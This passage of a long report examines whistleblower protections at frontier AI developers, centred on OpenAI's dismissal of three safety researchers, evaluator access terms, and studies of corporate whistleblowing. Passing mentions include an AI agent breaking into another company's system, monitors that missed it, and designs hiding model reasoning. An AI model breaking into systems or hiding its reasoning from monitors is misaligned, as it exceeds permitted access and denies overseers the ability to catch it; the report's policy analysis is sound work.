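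The letter also says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin notes that the lawmakers took this account from the New York Times and complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned it. The account is second-hand, and an executive might remember the exchange differently. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the July records through its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Developers can tune a monitor to catch an incident they already know about, so the replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next attack. But it suggests that the employees were right to think better monitoring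 could have helped.

### Would the law have protected them?

Even if everything the three researchers say is true, they might have no claim for what they told Greenblatt or METR, because neither is a recipient under SB 53. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls the most important existing protection for frontier developers' employees, doesn't cover disclosures to evaluators either. The briefing *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts recipients into employers, government bodies and everyone else, and treats any disclosure to the last group as public. Under that classification, a confidential message to an evaluator that OpenAI had invited in is a public disclosure.

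Balesni and Korbak would have a better case based on their conversations inside OpenAI, because California also protects some internal reports and the executives who heard from them may well qualify as recipients. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI dismissed them because of what they had told their bosses, and the messages to Greenblatt would matter mainly as OpenAI's explanation for the dismissals.

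They would also need to have reported the right kind of problem. A design that hides a model's reasoning breaks no obvious law. A safety researcher could argue under SB 53 that it creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but a proposal that the whole industry avoid such designs seems more like a policy argument than a report about a particular model. The researcher's claim would be much stronger if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework to monitor its models' reasoning and was about to release a model whose reasoning it couldn't monitor. Korbak's worry about METR's access concerned a real break-in, but he objected to the scope of the inquiry. If he also told a manager that the break-in was illegal, the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) means that report could be protected even though the manager already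 knew.

Permission to talk to an outsider can depend on the person, the subject and the channel. Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak's assignment was to deal with METR, but OpenAI had not approved Signal. The researchers may therefore be right that OpenAI authorised the conversations, even if they broke a company rule in having them, as OpenAI says.

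The duty to preserve evidence could have given OpenAI a good reason to object to the disappearing messages, although it has not publicly cited this reason. The duty applies to companies that expect lawsuits, and by September 2026 OpenAI faced an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity incidents. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC reminded companies that the duty covers messages that delete themselves. Korbak's point about security is also fair, since a message that no longer exists can't be stolen. An employee in his position needed to be told whether security or preserving evidence took priority.

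An at-will employer can dismiss someone even for a conversation it approved, as long as its motive isn't one the law forbids. Section 1102.5 protects a qualifying report even when reporting is part of the employee's duties, so Korbak would not lose protection merely because he was doing his job, but his report would still have to qualify.

### When nobody knows where the line is

A company can effectively require staff to get consent before talking to outsiders without putting that rule in writing. If staff know that some contacts with outsiders are welcome and others lead to dismissal, but cannot tell which are which, they can be safe only by asking about each contact or avoiding outsiders altogether. Either way, the company controls their communication with outsiders. An unwritten rule is in some ways worse than a clause like KBR's, because a regulator has no text to strike out.

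The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, and frightened colleagues are probably more likely to contact him than contented ones. But even staff who didn't believe OpenAI had retaliated had reason to become more careful, because the company had dismissed METR's main contact without explaining publicly what he had done wrong.

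On November 16 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models from inside the company. The terms for Apollo, a research group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, are unusually explicit about contact with employees. OpenAI approves a list of staff whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. Apollo also may not publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

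Suppose the engineer who knew about the undisclosed break-in worked under these terms and was not on the list. She could approach an assessor, but the assessor would have to inform the company before hearing her out. Her employer would therefore learn that she had come forward before she had told anyone what she knew. If she had been on the list, Apollo could have listened to her, looked for the log if it fell within the material OpenAI had agreed to provide, and published the finding if the log confirmed it.

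The attestation rule is easier to defend than the list. It keeps rumours out of a published report, and if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

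Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's Slack. She said staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing." Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after such a promise.

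Anthropic's arrangement with METR has the opposite default, so staff should share information unless it falls into a named category. An Anthropic engineer who found the same logs could read the exceptions, see that they cover model architecture but not break-ins, and talk about what she found. Neither arrangement gives her legal protection if the company later says she misread it. But it is much easier to follow a short list of forbidden subjects without asking for guidance than a short list of permitted colleagues.

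### Telling a breach from a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that conceals the real one. Employers have an advantage in disputes over pretext because they hold the messages in which managers discussed the dismissal, and because nearly every employee has broken some rule. California law partly offsets this advantage. An employee suing under section 1102.5 doesn't have to prove that the employer's reason was false, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Once she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the employer has the same heavy burden of proof as under SB 53, so it can lose even if she did break a rule.

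A dismissed researcher does not need to prove malice either. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not show that the employer meant to retaliate. That act also uses the test of whether the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. A manager who dismisses a researcher because her warnings have made her "hard to trust" may therefore break the law even if he sincerely believes he is protecting the company.

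Courts usually infer an employer's motive from circumstances. Timing is the most common evidence, and here it fits both accounts. The three had been pressing for more monitoring and more outside access for months, and OpenAI dismissed them shortly after Altman had publicly promised that access. But the immediate trigger seems to have been a press leak on September 1. They had also criticised the company for months without losing their jobs, so OpenAI could have punished them for criticism earlier if it had wanted to. Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did.

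An employer also invites suspicion when its explanation changes. OpenAI's public explanation has always been the mishandling of information, but it has widened from a breach of procedures to a broader breach of trust and, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, a "pattern of misconduct". Wang's case is more awkward for the company because she says it dismissed her over access to an executive's email, and its spokeswoman later said it had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI might mean that the problem was what she opened or did next, but it would have to say so under oath, and a lawyer would ask why nobody had given her that reason in writing at the time.

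The best evidence would probably be how the employer treated colleagues who did the same thing. According to The Wall Street Journal, "others" went into the same security meetings. If five of them had also used Signal with disappearing messages to talk to outsiders, but had not argued for more monitoring and were only warned, a court could reasonably suspect that the advocacy explained the harsher treatment. That suspicion would mostly disappear if OpenAI had also dismissed people in sales or hardware for the same conduct. The same comparison would apply to the engineer. If her employer dismissed her for emailing a log to herself, she should find out how many of her teammates had done that while debugging and kept their jobs.

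A court would also ask who made the decision and what they knew. If the security team had found a message containing a secret design and recommended dismissal without knowing about the researchers' proposals, OpenAI would have a strong defence. The defence would be weaker if an executive who had resisted METR's access had chosen whose phones to check. A dismissal based on an honest mistake about a leak might still be lawful, as the Sixth Circuit reasoned in Niswander's case.

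The investigation file could resolve much of this. If lawyers ran the inquiry, OpenAI might claim that the file is privileged. But in *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court reasoned that an employer cannot defend itself by citing the quality of its investigation and also keep the investigation secret. If the researchers' contracts require private arbitration, the researchers might get the file, but the public might never learn what was in it.

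### Earlier and parallel dismissals

In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had earlier sent board members a memo about weak security, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

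If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI told him that his dismissal was linked to his warning, which is the kind of evidence Korbak says he lacks. Aschenbrenner might still have struggled to win a case in 2024, because weak security is not necessarily illegal. Grassley's bill would help someone in his position because it covers security lapses and protects internal reports.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive responsible for product policy. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), by the campaign group Demand Progress, she had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation false,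 and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

Her case is harder to assess than the researchers' because the stated reason for her dismissal is unrelated to her warnings. In the disputes over leaks, outsiders can ask whether the information was secret and whether the contact had approval. Judging an allegation about how someone treated a colleague requires witnesses and personnel records that an employer has good reasons not to publish, and the allegation could be true even if all her warnings were correct.

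A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a lawsuit in June 2026. Unless the parties settle early or a judge sends the case to arbitration, each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's records, so a lawsuit is more likely than an exchange of posts on X to show why an employer dismissed someone.

### How little a few cases can show

These disputes can't show that AI developers routinely punish people who raise concerns, or that OpenAI does so more than its rivals. They became public because the people involved were prominent, willing to talk and free to do so. They would not include someone who accepted a settlement with a confidentiality clause, someone whose manager quietly stopped inviting her to meetings, or employees whose warnings their companies acted on.

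AIWI has compiled what happened to six named AI whistleblowers. Three founded organisations that now work on holding AI companies to account, one still works for the company where they raised concerns, and one won their legal case but cannot find work. Half are known to have had legal support, though AIWI thinks the true number is probably higher. These cases are a poor guide to the prospects of an engineer who would rather stay anonymous, because all six people chose to be named.

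Measuring retaliation requires knowing how many employees raised concerns, how many of them later lost their jobs, and how often similar colleagues who raised none lost theirs. Suppose 200 people at a developer raise concerns in a year and it dismisses three of them. Three is the expected number if the developer dismisses 1.5 percent of comparable staff anyway, but if it normally dismisses 0.1 percent, the rate is fifteen times higher than usual and needs explaining. OpenAI says that critical debates about safety happen there every day, so the number of employees who raise concerns may be large, but outsiders don't know that number or the usual dismissal rate.

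## Evidence on what makes insiders report or stay silent

Nobody outside the AI developers knows how often they retaliate against staff, but economists have studied whistleblowing in industries where courts and regulators keep better records. Most of their work concerns corporate fraud and unsafe workplaces. Their findings on money and the fear of dismissal are fairly consistent. There is less evidence on secrecy agreements, and very little from AI companies.

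### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all 216 reported cases of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. Employees detected 17 percent of the frauds, more than any other group, while the SEC detected 6.6 percent, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Some of these percentages do not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 216, so they probably exclude frauds that companies disclosed themselves, in which case employees exposed a smaller share of the full sample.

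Employees were much more likely to expose fraud where they could be paid for it by law. People who sue under the False Claims Act can keep part of the money the government recovers, and health care companies do a lot of business with the government. In the final version of the paper, published in 2010, employees detected 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. But the sample included few health care cases, and fraud may be easier for employees to recognise in health care, where a billing clerk might see a false invoice, than in industries where the fraud is in the company's accounts.

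The study also covers only exposed frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the same three economists estimated that about two-thirds of frauds never come to light. The earlier figures therefore show who exposed known frauds, but not how many employees knew about the others and said nothing.

In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel concluded that offering money could reduce reporting when people already felt a moral duty to report. They had asked more than 2,000 employees how they would react to hypothetical misconduct, and people don't always behave as they predict in a survey. Still, many AI safety researchers took their jobs because the technology worries them, so a reward might influence them less than it influenced hospital staff.

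### The cost of speaking

Whistleblowers often suffer for reporting. In the fraud cases, 82 percent of the employees whose names were known said their company had dismissed them, forced them out or substantially changed their duties. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, surveyed the federal workforce in 2010. About a third of those who thought someone had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. Both figures rely on whistleblowers' own accounts, and neither shows whether fear of retaliation keeps other people silent.

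Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether fear of losing their jobs keeps employees from reporting, using large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly for employees without making their workplaces more dangerous. When benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated at companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring, where retaliation was more likely.

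The extra violations suggest that many of the new complaints were genuine, but inspectors who follow up more complaints will probably find more violations anyway. States also do not raise benefits at random, so something else about their economies or politics could have encouraged complaints.

Unemployment benefits are too small to matter to the engineer who found the logs of the break-in. California has long capped them at $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks. The total of $11,700 is about 2 percent of the median annual pay that Gitau and colleagues cited for engineers at Anthropic. By the same reasoning, she might be more willing to report if the law protected her equity or quickly put her back on the payroll while her case continued. Nobody seems to have tested this on people with so much money at stake.

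### When states weakened NDAs

Beginning in 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied what workers then wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers. Average ratings fell by about 5 percent, equivalent to a drop from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Reviews contained more negative information, and workers sent more complaints to federal agencies. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves when they wrote something negative, which suggests they were less afraid.

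As Sockin and colleagues acknowledge, the laws strengthened protection against retaliation as well as weakening NDAs, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from the weaker NDAs. The laws also followed the #MeToo movement, which had already encouraged people to talk about harassment. And writing a bad review is very different from reporting a dangerous product to a regulator.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that newspapers and other business media also published more articles about affected companies after states weakened NDAs covering misconduct, particularly articles about legal issues and corporate social responsibility. The articles became more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. The increase was concentrated among companies with many employees and high media visibility. Holstead and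 colleagues infer that employees were sharing more negative information, which is plausible but hard to confirm because reporters rarely identify confidential sources. The study relies on the same wave of state laws as the Glassdoor research, so it is not a fully independent test.

More than half of private employers in the United States now use nondisclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. In the 2026 *PNAS* version of their paper, Sockin and colleagues argue that this secrecy also harms employers who treat their staff well, because job applicants can't tell them apart from the rest. An AI developer that handles safety incidents honestly has a similar problem, because recruits learn little from any praise from its own staff if its rivals' former employees have promised not to criticise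 those rivals.

### Confidentiality for the person reporting

Defenders of secrecy can point to evidence that confidentiality produces more reports. American pilots once sent the FAA no hazard reports in six months, but they now send NASA tens of thousands a year. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. Danish officials said that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase does not show how much the protection achieved by itself.

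Results from hospitals are less encouraging. In 2012 the inspector general of the U.S. health department found that hospital staff had used their reporting systems for only about 14 percent of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. In most of the other cases, staff had not thought they should report the event. In a survey published in 2006, Australian doctors and nurses most often said they didn't report because of a lack of feedback about earlier reports. Federal employees in the 2010 survey similarly cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about what might happen to them for making it.

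Confidentiality therefore seems to help people who are afraid to report, but does little for people who do not recognise a danger or who expect nobody to act. Both problems could arise at an AI developer. OpenAI, for example, missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

Aviation's reporting schemes pass on the facts without revealing who reported them. When insiders need their employer's consent to speak, the employer can learn who they are and withhold the facts. No study appears to have measured how many reports consent requirements prevent, or whether they make the evidence that institutions release more accurate.

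### Outside reports and internal ones

According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, the SEC reported in 2021 that three-quarters of the people who had received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter inside their organisations. Companies have long argued that employees who can go straight to a regulator will stop telling their managers, who could fix the problem sooner, but the available figures do not suggest that this happens often.

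The SEC designed its programme to encourage internal reporting. If an employee tells her company first and contacts the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her as having reported to it on the day she told her company, so she doesn't risk losing an award to a colleague who went directly to the SEC. But the figure covers only people who won awards, and it does not show whether employees reported internally more often before the awards existed.

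If outside channels did reduce internal reporting, that could be harmful. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. AIWI notes that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This may mean that managers fixed problems before they grew, or that well-run companies both attract reports and avoid lawsuits.

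### What is known about AI developers

AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers. It says a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One former insider said managers would automatically find out if an employee attended whistleblowing training. AIWI gives no sample size, so "a large share" could mean a handful of people. It also campaigns for better protections, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk to it.

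A larger survey may eventually give better answers. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous questionnaire that asks staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI what risks they see and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results. Participation is voluntary and employees need not name their employer, so even if many respond, the results might not support comparisons between companies.

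More information is available about written policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. The table shows the overall averages and five of the individual scores for the American developers.

| Developer | Overall | Anonymous two-way reporting | Impartial recipient | Protection for going public | NDA exceptions for safety | Appeals |
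|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Google | 5.6 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other four companies, from China and France, scored 0.5 or less. The institute gives zero when it has no information, so a low score can mean a bad policy or an unpublished one. It also relied on companies' answers to its own questionnaire, which matters most for Google, whose detailed policies are internal. AIWI cites an older evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

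OpenAI's low score for impartiality reflects a concern that Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had already raised. OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. OpenAI has improved on deadlines, however. In late 2025 it reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its policy set none for acknowledging or resolving reports. Its January 2026 policy earned full marks for setting deadlines of seven days to acknowledge reports and three months to give feedback.

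This evidence does not show whether the policies work. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation, and for independent certification. Meta received a fairly good overall score while it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, months before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

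The Future of Life Institute suggests a better test, which a developer passes if at least 70 percent of its staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and if it has had no credible case of retaliation for two years. No frontier developer appears to have published such a survey, though any of them could run one in a week.

Some insiders avoid official channels. AIWI collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which people at AI and technology companies took concerns anonymously to journalists. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. AIWI used public sources to select these cases and its six named ones from more than 70, so the selected cases are not evidence of how many insiders prefer the press. In one of the 16 cases, insiders said that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to compare leaked articles with internal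 messages and identify who had seen the information. If that is accurate, the engineer could be easier to trace than she expects, even if she never copies a file.

Official counts would help, but California's attorney general does not have to publish a first annual summary of reports under SB 53 until January 2027. The EU AI Office appears to have no comparable deadline for publishing how many reports its online tool receives. The counts will also be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that developers are safe, that their staff are frightened, or that few people know the reporting channel exists. Researchers would need to combine the counts with surveys of how many employees saw something worrying and decided not to report it.

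### From fraud to AI dangers

Research on rewards is the hardest to apply to AI safety, because governments usually pay whistleblowers from the money they recover. If the engineer's colleague persuades a regulator to block the release of the model that can explain how to make a virus more contagious, there may be no fine to share, even though her warning could have prevented far more harm than a tip about false invoices. A legislature could pay fixed awards instead, but the health care figures do not show how well those would work, particularly for people who already earn several hundred thousand dollars a year.

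Fraud researchers can also often check whether whistleblowers were right, because many cases end with a judgment, a settlement or corrected accounts. A warning about a future danger may never get such a test. If the company delays the model and nothing happens, its critics will credit the warning, while its managers will say the danger was never real. Experts may disagree about this even after reading the same transcript. Researchers could therefore count how many more warnings a new law produced without knowing whether the additional ones were right.

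The engineer's own report is closer to the complaints that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied. An investigator can use a log to confirm that an agent entered another company's system, much as an inspector can confirm that a machine has no guard. So the existing evidence is a better guide to reports of incidents than to reports that forecast what a model might do.

Finally, an engineer at a frontier developer may have only half a dozen possible employers if she wants to keep doing the same work, and their managers may know one another. A nurse who loses her job for reporting a hospital can apply to many others. The engineer is therefore probably more afraid of a bad reputation than most of the people in these studies. But developers compete fiercely for experienced staff, and at least one of OpenAI's public critics found a job at Anthropic.

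Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by following whistleblowers' careers. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos used court records, a professional networking site and background checks to follow up to 1,168 people who had filed suits under the False Claims Act. AI has far too few public cases for a study like that, so it is unclear whether Lukasz Krupski's experience is typical or very unusual. Krupski, the whistleblower in AIWI's collection who won in court but could not find work, had reported safety problems at Tesla and received about £10,000.
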